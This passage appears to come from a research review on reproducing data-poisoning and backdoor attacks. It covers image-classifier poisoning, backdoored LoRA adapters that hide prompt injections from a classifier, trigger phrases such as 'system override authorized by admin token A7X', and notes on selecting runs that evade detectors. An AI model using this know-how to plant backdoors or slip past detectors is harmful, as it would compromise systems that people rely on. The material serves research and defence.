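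The same comparison is weaker evidence about the four older attacks, because they already did poorly in the transfer test. Schwarzschild and colleagues report transfer success rates of 22% in one table and 16% in another for feature collision, and 33% and 24% for convex polytope. Both attacks fell to zero when a ResNet-18 was trained from scratch. The hidden trigger succeeded only 10% or 2% of the time in the transfer test, and the clean-label backdoor 5% or 3%. For the hidden trigger, the explanation from its objective is therefore better support than these numbers. A later test adds a little evidence. Souri and colleagues allowed pixel changes of 16 out of 255, twice the benchmark's limit, and the hidden trigger still averaged only 4.09% across three networks trained from random weights, so the strict limit cannot be the whole reason for its failure.

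One result goes against the simple account. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) changed only the objective in the procedure from their paper *Witches' Brew*, keeping the networks, augmentation and training the same. They made poisoned data on one network, trained eight new networks on it from random weights, and repeated this for ten target images.

| Network and limit on pixel changes | Feature collision | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching |
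|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 16 out of 255 | 1.25% | 3.75% | 90.00% |
| Six-layer convolutional network, 32 out of 255 | 52.50% | 78.75% | 86.25% |

Both feature-based objectives failed on the ResNet-18, as expected from the argument about φ and ψ. They often worked on the small network, even though it also started from new random weights. Perhaps shallow networks that learn from the same images end up with more similar features, or perhaps the doubled pixel changes matter more. The results in the table are consistent with either explanation. A feature-based attack can therefore still work on a network trained from new random weights, and a team that gets 50% on one network and 1% on another may have made no mistake.

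### Poison designed for networks that do not exist yet

*MetaPoison* (2020) describes the first attack that used correctly labeled poison and no trigger to make deep networks trained from random weights mislabel a chosen image. The attack simulates a few steps of the victim's training and adjusts the poison according to the outcome, using many networks at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues estimate that this takes as much computation as 8,893 passes of ordinary training.

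Their own attack, *gradient matching*, is much cheaper. A gradient is the list of adjustments to the weights that would change the error on some examples fastest, and training moves the weights a small step along it at a time. An attacker who could insert the target image with the wrong label would get the result directly, since training would then fit that label. Gradient matching imitates the effect of that forbidden example. It changes correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points the same way as the gradient of the mislabelled target:

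$$\mathcal{B}=1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{target}},\,g_{\text{poison}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{target}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poison}}\|}$$

Here g_target is the gradient for the target image with the attacker's label, and g_poison is the sum of the gradients for the poisoned images with their true labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so B is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If the two gradients stay aligned throughout training, each step that fits the poisoned images also pushes the target towards the attacker's label.

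This objective suits a new network better because it involves the weights of all layers and requires a direction of movement instead of a position in one network's feature space. It still depends on a trained network. Geiping and colleagues minimise B for one fixed set of weights, so experiments are needed to show whether the alignment holds for the weights that a victim's network passes through during training. When they measured the alignment in a ResNet-18 during training, it stayed positive to the end with the poisoned data and was consistently negative with clean data.

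Augmentation also weakened this attack. With pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255 and 1% of the training images poisoned, it always succeeded when the victim did not augment the images, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim did. When Geiping and colleagues applied random crops and flips while computing the poison, the success rate against a victim using augmentation rose to 91.25%.

On the benchmark, which halves the allowed pixel changes, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured an average success rate of 26% for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10. The rate was 45% on ResNet-18, the type of network used to make the poison, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Geiping and colleagues report an average of 29.67% for the same test, mainly because they got 36% on MobileNetV2. When they made the poison on two networks of each type, the rate on VGG11 rose to 35%. So the poison works better on the types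 of network used to make it, and making it on a mix of types reduces the gap.

The benchmark also tests the attacks on networks trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials, Witches' Brew in 32% and feature collision in 4%, while the other three older attacks never succeeded. Aghakhani and colleagues find their result interesting because they had designed Bullseye Polytope for transfer learning. To save computing time, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran only 25 trials per attack, so Bullseye Polytope succeeded 11 times and Witches' Brew 8 times. The 12-point difference between their rates is smaller than its standard error of about 14 points, so it does not show which attack is better. Still, 11 successes in 25 trials are enough to contradict the idea that poison made from one network's features always fails against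 a network trained from scratch.

Souri and colleagues extended gradient matching to backdoors with a hidden patch. Their main addition, meant to address the gap between the attacker's network and the victim's, is to periodically retrain their own network on the current poison during the search, so that later changes suit a network that has learned from poisoned data. On a ResNet-18, this raised ASR from 63.49% to 85.27%. When they made the poison on a ResNet-18 and trained other types of network on it, ASR was 29.10% on MobileNetV2 and 31.96% on VGG11. An attack that still works after the victim trains from new random weights can thus lose more than half its ASR if the victim uses a different architecture.

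### From-scratch attacks in recent tests

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested gradient matching again, with far more runs than the earlier studies. They tried to get each of the first 100 airplane images in the CIFAR-10 test set misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and trained eight ResNet-18 networks from random weights for each of these 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.94%, well above the benchmark's 45% for ResNet-18. That doesn't necessarily mean the attack improved, because their victim networks trained for 40 passes over the data instead of 200, and the two tests may differ in other settings.

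The average describes few of the individual attacks. About 59% of them worked in all eight networks, and about 17% worked in fewer than 40% of runs. Xu and colleagues looked for a way to predict the difficulty of a target from clean training alone. They trained 100 networks without poison, checked after every pass whether each one classified the image correctly, and took the share of correct answers:

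$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t]$$

An image's ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the fraction of times it is classified correctly, averaged over several networks and over the passes of their training. Gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 airplane images with the highest EPA and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. Some low-EPA images need hardly any attack. In the full experiment, a clean model already predicted the attacker's class in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and attacker's class, and Xu and colleagues excluded these from a later analysis. EPA is also better at identifying extreme images than at ranking ordinary ones, since its correlation with attack success on 200 randomly chosen airplanes was only −0.144.

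Xu and colleagues' tests of Bullseye Polytope fit the benchmark's mixed results. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-13, they tried to get target images classified as birds. The attack always failed on images with high or middling EPA and succeeded 65.6% of the time on those with the lowest. On TinyImageNet with a VGG-16, it succeeded between 34% and 75% of the time, depending on the group of targets and the attacker's class, and EPA did not predict where it would do better. The attack therefore seems to work on TinyImageNet networks trained from scratch, and poor results on CIFAR-10 do not carry over to that dataset. Xu and colleagues left out convex polytope because a single attack took more than an hour. They also did not study backdoors, so their results add no evidence about the hidden-trigger and clean-label attacks.

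Language models may be less sensitive to the choice of network. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that their poisoned text works regardless of which model produced it and which model trains on it.

The choice of targets also makes image attacks harder to reproduce. Geiping and colleagues based most of their CIFAR-10 figures on ten randomly drawn targets. Another team could train the same network on poison from the same code and report a very different success rate if its ten targets included more images like the airplanes at 47% and fewer like those at 94%.

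## Chance differences between training runs and the choice of which run to publish

Two teams can train the same network on the same poisoned data with the same settings and get different ASRs, because every training run involves random choices. The size of the difference depends heavily on the attack. ASR varied by less than half a point over five seeds when Tajalli and colleagues retrained the patch attack, but by tens of points between the traffic-sign classifiers that Choudhary and colleagues edited. Where the spread is large, a team that trains ten models and publishes the best one has published an unusual model.

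### Where the randomness comes from

| Source | What changes between runs | Does a seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random numbers that training starts from (in LoRA fine-tuning, only those of the add-on) | Yes |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and when the network sees them | Yes |
| Augmentation | The random flips and crops of each image | Yes |
| Choice of poisoned examples | Which clean examples the attacker alters | Yes, if the poisoning script uses the seed |
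| Hardware and software libraries | Tiny rounding differences, for example when a graphics card adds numbers in a varying order | No |

Changing one source of randomness can make test accuracy vary between runs almost as much as changing all of them, because training magnifies small differences. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) gives the initial weights, the data order and the augmentation a seed each, and varies one seed while holding the other two fixed. Over 4,000 runs of 64 passes through the training data, changing only the initial weights gave test accuracy a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 when all three changed. The same paper disturbed networks slightly during training and found that the earlier the disturbance came, the more the final predictions disagreed with those of an undisturbed network from the same seed. These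 figures are for ordinary accuracy, and ASR can vary far more.

A team that fixes the data order but lets the initial weights vary should therefore expect almost as much scatter as a team that fixes nothing. Even fixing every seed may not give identical models. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) held everything constant and got identical networks on a CPU, but on a GPU the weights of repeated runs diverged within 100 steps and the finished networks disagreed on a significant share of inputs. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) measured how small the initial difference can be. In one test, arithmetic that varied between runs changed a single operation's output by 0.003%. Users of cuDNN, the library in that test, cannot control this variation with a seed, but they can switch it off and lose about 15% of their speed. The 2023 variance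 study calls training deterministic once all three seeds are fixed, which is true only if the hardware and libraries behave the same way each time.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) summarises earlier work in which small or fine-tuned language models diverged even though every seed was fixed. In other work it summarises, changing the seed of a harmless fine-tuning run changed how harmful the model's answers were overall. It also cites an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement between predictions than changing the fine-tuning seed. Two fine-tuning runs can therefore differ noticeably even when they start from the same base model.

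The choice of poisoned examples is the only source of variation in the table that ordinary training doesn't have. A team could say it followed the published recipe whether it downloaded the original poisoned data, which removes this variation, or ran the poisoning script with its own seed, which brings it back.

### One seed, then three

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how different an attack can look with several seeds instead of one. Lelle trains LoRA adapters, which are add-ons that people share online as small files, for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small public language model. The adapters are meant to classify a user's prompt as INJECTION or BENIGN, where an injection is text that tries to make a language model ignore its instructions.

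To plant the backdoor, Lelle copies some of the injection prompts, puts the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy, labels the copies BENIGN, and adds them to the 546 clean training examples. (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) Training lasts 200 steps of 16 examples each, so the model sees each poisoned example five or six times. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 60 injection prompts in the test set that the adapter fails to flag when the trigger precedes them. An answer that is neither INJECTION nor BENIGN counts as a success for the attacker.

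Lelle first trained one adapter at each of six poison counts with a single seed. ASR was 1.7% (one prompt out of 60) with no poison and with 10 poisoned examples, 0% with 3 and 5, and 100% with 25 and 50. Lelle points out that one seed at widely spaced counts cannot show whether ASR jumps suddenly between 10 and 25 examples, as these results suggest, or rises gradually with a lot of scatter. The next experiment therefore trained three adapters, each with a different seed, at every count from 15 to 24.

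The table gives the mean ASR and standard deviation that Lelle reports, and the last column corrects the standard deviation. Lelle appears to use the formula that divides by the number of runs. The usual formula for estimating the variation across all possible runs from a few divides by one less. Another experiment in the paper lists the result of each run: 81.7%, 90.0% and 66.7%. Their standard deviation is 11.8 points by the usual formula and 9.6 by the other, and Lelle reports 9.7. For three runs, the correction multiplies the standard deviation by 1.22.

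| Poisoned examples | Mean ASR | Reported standard deviation (points) | Corrected standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 | 10.5 |
| 16 | 30.6% | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 | 17.0 |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 | 20.9 |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 | 26.6 |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 | 7.8 |

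ASR rises gradually, from about 31% at 15 examples, and does not reach 90% until 23. Within this transition zone, Lelle describes 18 to 22 examples as the part with high variance and 23 as the start of reliable success. The corrected standard deviation is about 19 points for the counts from 18 to 22 taken together, and 6 points for 23 and 24. Some of this drop occurs because runs that average 94% cannot score much higher.

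Clean accuracy averaged between 94.5% and 96.8% at every count, so adapters whose backdoor barely worked looked the same on ordinary prompts as those whose backdoor worked well.

Lelle concludes that the scatter comes from which injection prompts the attacker happens to copy, since some draws of 22 prompts produced an effective backdoor and others did not. The experiment can't show this because one seed in Lelle's code sets the choice of poisoned prompts, the initial weights of the adapter and the order of the training data, so all three changed together from run to run. Training several adapters on one fixed set of 20 poisoned prompts, with new initial weights and data order each time, would show how much scatter remains. Releasing the poisoned prompts would remove most of the scatter between reproductions if Lelle is right, but very little if the initial weights are responsible.

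### What three runs can show

The figures at 20 examples allow a closer look. Part of the difference between runs could come from the test, because 60 prompts are a small sample of all the prompts that the adapter might meet. If an adapter's true ASR is 72.8%, its score on 60 random prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.728\times 0.272}{60}}\approx 0.057$$

or about 6 points. The reported spread between seeds is three times that, and the corrected spread 3.6 times. Even if all the test error showed up as differences between runs, removing it would lower the corrected standard deviation only from 20.9 to about 20.1 points. Nearly all of the spread comes from training, and a longer test would not reduce it.

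The mean of 72.8% is also uncertain, because it rests on three runs. With so few runs, a 95% interval uses the multiplier 4.30 from the t-distribution, not the familiar 1.96:

$$\bar{p}\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{3}}=0.728\pm 4.30\times\frac{0.209}{\sqrt{3}}\approx 0.73\pm 0.52$$

With Lelle's uncorrected figure of 0.171, the margin would be 0.42. Either way, the interval extends past 100%, so the three runs rule out little except a backdoor that works less than about a fifth or a third of the time, depending on the figure used. To estimate the mean within 10 points at this spread, a team would need about 20 runs.

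Three runs give even less information about the spread. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study unrelated to backdoors, trained one LoRA configuration three times, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on its benchmark. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. The study found that the difference between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe it had tried. It also suggests that the scatter may come from an occasional failure, with about one run in three scoring some 8 points low. A standard deviation describes that kind of pattern poorly.

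The same caution applies to individual rows of Lelle's table. The 5.5-point spread at 19 examples, in the middle of the high-variance range, is probably luck, and the very low 2.4-point spread at 23 may be partly luck too. Comparing the pooled results for 18–22 examples with those for 23–24 gives stronger evidence that the spread narrows than comparing any two rows.

The paper's summary of its results cites 25 examples. For this trigger and this kind of adapter, the 100% at 25 examples comes from a single seed. A later passage refers to three seeds, but the three-seed sweep ended at 24 examples, with a mean of 93.9%. The true average at 25 is probably high, though three runs might not all have reached 100%.

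### Other models and another trigger

Lelle repeated the attack on a larger Qwen model, on Llama 3.2 1B from a different model family, with another trigger, and with adapters of a different size. Each row below summarises three seeds. "Rank" sets the adapter's size and is 16 unless the row gives another value.

| Model and trigger | Poisoned examples | Lowest ASR | Mean ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
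| Qwen 2.5 7B, RFC trigger | 5 | 3.3% | 25.6% | 58.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, RFC trigger | 7 | 58.3% | 66.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, RFC trigger | 10 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, RFC trigger | 15 | 91.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RFC trigger | 25 | 27–30% | 70.6% | 88–97% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, "system override authorized by admin token A7X" | 25 | 66.7% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, RFC trigger, rank 8 | 25 | 51.7% | 52.8% | 55.0% |

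The larger Qwen model's results also vary widely in a transition zone, but at much lower example counts. They vary most at 5 examples, where the smaller model's single run had an ASR of 0%. On Llama, two adapters learned the backdoor well at 25 examples and one mostly did not. A team that retrained the attack on Llama once and happened to get the weak run would see an ASR of about 30%, where Lelle reports 100% for Qwen, and could reasonably think that the attack does not carry over.

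The last row is an exception. With a rank-8 adapter, the mean ASR was close to 50%, in the middle of the range where results varied most in the other rows, yet the three seeds differed by only two prompts out of 60. The runs may have agreed by chance, or a small adapter may limit the backdoor in the same way whatever the seed. An ASR near 50% therefore does not always mean that the next run will be very different.

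The 7B results also show how a paper's summary can feature a single run. The list of contributions at the start of the paper gives an ASR of 58% at 5 poisoned examples for this model, which is the highest result from three seeds. The other two gave 3.3% and 15.0%, and the mean was 25.6%, less than half the figure in the list. This doesn't look like deliberate selection, since Lelle mentions an earlier version of the 7B analysis that used only one seed, and the section on the 7B model reports all three. But someone who reads only the list would not see the lower results.

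Retraining on another base model can also change which inputs set off the backdoor. Lelle tested the finished adapters by putting about 40 other phrases in front of the prompts. With Qwen 1.5B and 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations that also gave a section number set off the backdoor 96% of the time, but citations of other standards in the same format did so only 17% of the time, so the model had mainly learned to react to "RFC". The two successful Llama adapters were trained on the same kind of data but learned to react to the trigger's first word, "per". Phrases that began with those letters worked 84–90% of the time on average, and all others 6–10%. One of Lelle's control phrases, the nonsense string "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", set off the backdoor in at least 85% of prompts. With the second trigger, Qwen learned a combination of several words instead, and none of the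 RFC phrases worked. A team that measured only the ASR of the original trigger would miss these differences.

### Detectors and the seed

Lelle also built two detectors for people who download an adapter and don't know the trigger. One runs the adapter on injection prompts with each of 21 phrases in front of them, and measures how far the most effective phrase stands out from the average. The other doesn't run the adapter. It computes the typical size of a change in each of the 196 weight matrices that the adapter changes, then takes the standard deviation of these sizes.

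Lelle tested the phrase detector and the weight detector on 34 adapters for the 1.5B model, 4 clean ones and the 30 poisoned ones from the transition-zone sweep. Both detectors had an AUC of 1.000, meaning that every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one. When the phrase set contained no RFC citations, which is more realistic for a defender who has not guessed the trigger, the phrase detector missed 5 of the 30 poisoned adapters, all of which the weight detector detected. Those five had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, and four came from the same seed.

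On the 7B model the weight detector nearly stopped working, with an AUC of 0.645 on 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, because the weight statistic varied more with the training seed than with poisoning. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only about a quarter of one on the 7B model. Every 7B adapter trained with seed 1, clean or poisoned, had a statistic between 5.73 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.00 × 10⁻⁵, and every one trained with seed 42 had a statistic between 6.23 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. Lelle says that more clean adapters would not help, since the clean range already covers almost all of the poisoned one.

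The phrase detector did better. With the threshold from the 1.5B model, it flagged every poisoned adapter that Lelle tested on the 7B model and on Llama, and neither of the two clean ones. The detector failed for the second trigger when the phrase set contained nothing similar to that trigger. In that case, the measure of how far one phrase stands out was 0.029 for the clean adapter and 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031 for the three poisoned ones.

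The small number of clean adapters also limits what "zero false positives" means here. Lelle sets each threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter trained by the same process with a new seed would be as likely as any of the others to score highest, so it would have a one in five chance of exceeding the threshold and being counted as poisoned.

The Llama test of the weight detector is weaker still. The statistic from the 1.5B model failed there (its AUC was 0.556), but four of the 19 statistics Lelle computed perfectly separated the three poisoned adapters from the three clean ones. There are 20 ways to pick three adapters out of six, so a useless statistic would rank the three poisoned ones highest by chance one time in 20. With 19 statistics, one perfect score by luck would not be surprising, and the four that succeeded mostly measure closely related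 things. Lelle calls the test a weak guarantee for similar reasons.

### Publishing the best run

Researchers often train a model several times while developing an attack. If they report the run with the highest attack success rate, the published figure is higher than a new run will usually reach, and the gap grows with the number of runs and the spread between them.

Suppose that the ASRs of repeated runs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected value of the best of m runs is then

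$$E\left[\max(X_1,\dots,X_m)\right]=\mu+c_m\,\sigma$$

where c_m depends only on m. For Lelle's attack at 20 poisoned examples, with μ = 72.8%, the formula gives:

| Number of runs m | c_m | Best run with σ = 17.1 points | Best run with σ = 20.9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 87% | 90% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 93% | 97% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99% | 105% |

An ASR of 105% is impossible, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide and overstates the best run when m is large. Still, someone who trained five adapters and published the best would typically report an ASR above 90% for a recipe that averages 73%.

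Testing the released checkpoint would not reveal this. In the last column, the best of five runs exceeds the mean by 24 points. At most about 2 of those points come from luck with the 60 test prompts and would disappear on new prompts. The rest is a real property of that checkpoint, and a newly trained adapter will on average have an ASR about 24 points lower.

If a team publishes the best of m training runs and another team trains once more with the same recipe, the new run has an m/(m + 1) chance of scoring lower, whatever the distribution of scores, ignoring ties. For m = 5, that is 83%.

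Leaving out failed runs has a similar effect. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put eight backdoors into language models from three families by training them for 50 more steps on text that contained poisoned examples. They then removed one backdoor at a time to see whether others disappeared with it. They write that 50 steps were enough to plant the backdoors reliably and that they ignored the cases in which a model did not learn one. That is sensible for their question, because a backdoor has to be present before its removal can be studied. But the ASRs of the remaining models then describe only backdoors that were successfully planted, and measuring how often the recipe works requires counting the failures too.

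Excluding runs in which the model did not learn the backdoor can greatly change the reported attack success rate (ASR). On the evaluation with the higher scores, Lelle's Llama adapters had ASRs of 30.0%, 96.7% and 90.0% across three seeds, with a mean of 72%. If Lelle had excluded the 30% run, the mean would have been 93% and the range would have shrunk from 66.7 to 6.7 percentage points.

The best of m runs is the right figure for an attacker who ships a finished model, because that attacker also keeps only the best run. The paper must still give m, since it determines how much training the attack takes. If one run in three gives a usable backdoor, an attacker who trains five adapters has an 87% chance of getting at least one, and each adapter needs only 200 training steps. Such an attacker could also select for stealth. On the 7B model, the poisoned adapters from seed 1 had weight statistics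 below the average of the clean ones, and with 15 poisoned examples their ASR was still at least 91.7%.

For an attacker who can only plant data, the average attack success rate (ASR) and how often a run fails matter, not the best result from m runs. On Llama, an attacker hoping for the adapter with 97% ASR would have had about a one in three chance of getting the one near 30%.

### Swings within a run, and attacks that hold steady

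Researchers also choose when to stop training. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, studied systems in which several organisations hold different facts about the same people and train a model together without sharing the raw data. For example, an insurer might train a model with a hospital and a maker of fitness trackers, and one of the partners might plant a backdoor.

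When Zhao and colleagues ran the BAEVFL attack on a dataset of vehicles, its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 0% within two passes over the data and was back at 100% two passes later. Changing the random seed added more variation. One team could therefore report an ASR of 100% and another could measure 0% after training for two passes more or fewer. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and variance of ASR across both seeds and passes, not only the ASR of the last checkpoint.

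Their averages can hide this kind of behaviour. The reported ASR of 33.33% for BAEVFL on the vehicle data is an average over three possible target classes. An attack that always succeeded for one class and never for the other two would have this average, though other combinations of results would too.

The same study rebuilt nine attacks in one benchmark, with the same networks and training settings for all, and compared the results with published ASRs. Earlier papers often reported ASRs above 80% on CIFAR-10, but only two of the nine attacks exceeded that in the benchmark, at 88% and 92%. Four others stayed below 70%, and the remaining three reached 15%, 26% and 10%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the common settings, because each earlier paper had used its own. That seems likely, but errors in the rebuilding are also possible. More than half of the published methods they examined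 had no official code, and they contacted the original authors about methods whose results they couldn't match. The benchmark figures do not show how much of each gap came from chance.

For some attacks, the seed has little effect on ASR, so the choice of which run to publish hardly changes the reported figure. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, planted a backdoor in two image generators by editing some of their weights, and repeated this with six seeds. ASR was between 99.8% and 100% on one generator and between 99.3% and 100% on the other. The six runs on each generator started from the same trained weights, so they test the randomness of the editing step but not of the generator's own training. This may be one reason the results are steadier than those of Choudhary and colleagues, who repeated their edits on networks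 whose accuracy also changed from seed to seed.

Detection rates varied more between seeds than the attack success rate (ASR) did. On the first generator, one of the detectors that Chen and colleagues tried caught 36.4% of the triggered prompts with one seed and 12.0% with another, although the backdoor worked almost every time with both. An ASR near 100% can barely vary, so a stable ASR is weak evidence that other properties of the backdoor are stable. Reproducing a claim that an attack evades detection therefore requires several seeds, even if the ASR is the same in all of them.

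### Released checkpoints compared with fresh runs

The direct way to check whether a published backdoored model is typical would be to download it, repeat its training recipe several times, and see where its ASR falls among those of the new models. No published study appears to have done this, although several come close.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues retrained on clean data, so their experiment tested whether retraining removes a backdoor, not whether it reproduces one. Zhao and colleagues compared their rebuilt attacks with the figures in the original papers, not with the original models. Lelle has three runs per poison count and says the code, configuration files and trained adapters will be released with the paper. That would let another team compare rebuilt models with the originals for this attack.

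*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes how a client who pays others to train a network can detect a backdoor by repeating some of the training. Several servers rerun the same part of it, and the client uses the distances between the resulting models to find a server that has planted a backdoor. In the largest experiment, on the ImageNet photo collection, the rerun part was about one pass over the data and started from a trained network. Because these runs were short and shared their starting weights, the distances between them probably understate how much two complete reproductions would differ. The ImageNet experiment omits one attack because its official code ran out of memory.

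A proper comparison would need more runs than most studies have. Suppose a released checkpoint has a higher ASR than all n fresh runs. If the authors had published their first run, the checkpoint would be just another run of the recipe, and the chance that it came out highest would be 1/(n + 1). With three fresh runs that chance is 25%, so the result proves little. A team would need 19 fresh runs, all with lower ASRs, to bring the chance down to 5%. Fewer runs can be enough if the gap is much larger than the spread between runs, but the team then has to estimate the spread from those same few runs.

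The test also has to be identical for the old and new models. Lelle evaluated the three Llama adapters twice, and one of them had an ASR of 71.7% in one evaluation and 90.0% in the other, although the weights were the same. Lelle attributes the differences between evaluations to one to three prompts per adapter, but this adapter's results differed by 11 of 60 prompts. Another experiment in the paper uses the 1.5B adapter with 25 poisoned examples, which had an ASR of 100% on all 60 test prompts, and measures 73.3% on 30 triggered prompts. Lelle attributes this to the smaller test and to chance, but an adapter that missed all 60 prompts would also miss any 30 of them, so either the 30 prompts were not all from the original 60 or the measurement ran differently. A team that compared a released checkpoint's published ASR with its own measurements of new runs could mistake such a gap for an effect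 of retraining, so it should first run the released checkpoint through its own test.

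## Poison dose, clean data and other choices in the training recipe

Training more models averages out random variation between runs, but it does not correct for differences from the original recipe. A second team that uses less poison, different clean data or a different network can get ten runs that agree closely but all miss the published attack success rate (ASR).

### Poisoning rate and poison count

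Papers usually give the dose as a poisoning rate, like the 5% in the worked case. The same rate can mean very different amounts of poison, since 1% of 500 images is 5 images and 1% of 50,000 is 500. In tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the clean-label backdoor mostly failed with 5 poisoned images in 500 and mostly worked with 500 in 50,000.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters for language models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at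 random positions and ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document has the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model learns to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase was above 200 at the end of training for all four model sizes.

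| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoning rate is a poor guide to these results. In the smallest model, 100 poisoned documents failed to produce a backdoor even though they made up about 0.0014% of the tokens, almost nine times the share at which 250 documents worked in the largest model. A team that checked the 13-billion-parameter result on the 600-million-parameter model to save compute, and kept the rate at 0.00016%, would insert about 12 documents and probably find no backdoor.

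The number 250 is specific to this attack, with its poison spread thinly through the data. Souly and colleagues also continued training Pythia-6.9B, a public model with released intermediate checkpoints, and planted a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. When they packed more poison into each poisoned batch, the model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same ASR. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data, and dense batches provide fewer updates for the same amount of poison. With fully poisoned batches, the attack took about four batches of 1,024 examples, whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

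Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and GPT-3.5-Turbo behaved the same way. They chose not to release code or data that could help attackers, so anyone repeating these experiments has to rebuild them from the paper.

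### Clean data that creates the backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which a backdoor appears only after clean examples are added to a fixed set of poisoned ones. The results above suggest that adding clean examples should change little.

The researchers' main experiment uses Qwen3-8B, a public language model. They instructed it to answer everything in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so none of the poisoned examples contains a German word. The clean examples are lists that the same model wrote, without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A model trained on such lists can pick up a trait of the model that wrote them if both start from the same weights, an effect called subliminal learning.

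Clarke and colleagues then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B with LoRA and asked every copy ten everyday questions, five times each, with the name Michael in the prompt.

| Training data | Training length | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned examples | 10 passes | 0% |
| The same 5,000 | 8,210 steps | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned examples | 7,820 steps | At most 4% in any run |
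| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean | 10 passes (8,210 steps) | 72.0% |
| 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean | 1 pass (8,204 steps) | 84.0% |

The percentages are averages over three runs, except in the third row. With 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, the model never answered in German when the prompt had another name or no name.

The second and third rows show that extra training alone does not explain the backdoor. Ten passes over 105,000 examples take far more steps than ten passes over 5,000, but training on only the poison for about as many steps as the larger run gave almost no German. Clarke and colleagues ran this control only for the largest mixture, so longer training could still explain part of the gradual rise at smaller amounts of clean data.

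They also kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, 58.7% with 30% poison and 0% again with 100% poison. In a second set of runs by the same team, with newly generated data and a slightly different LoRA setting, the rate again rose and then fell. But it was 36.7% at 30% poison, 22 points lower than in the first set, and peaked at 46.0% with 35% poison. With three runs per setting, chance could account for much of the 22-point gap.

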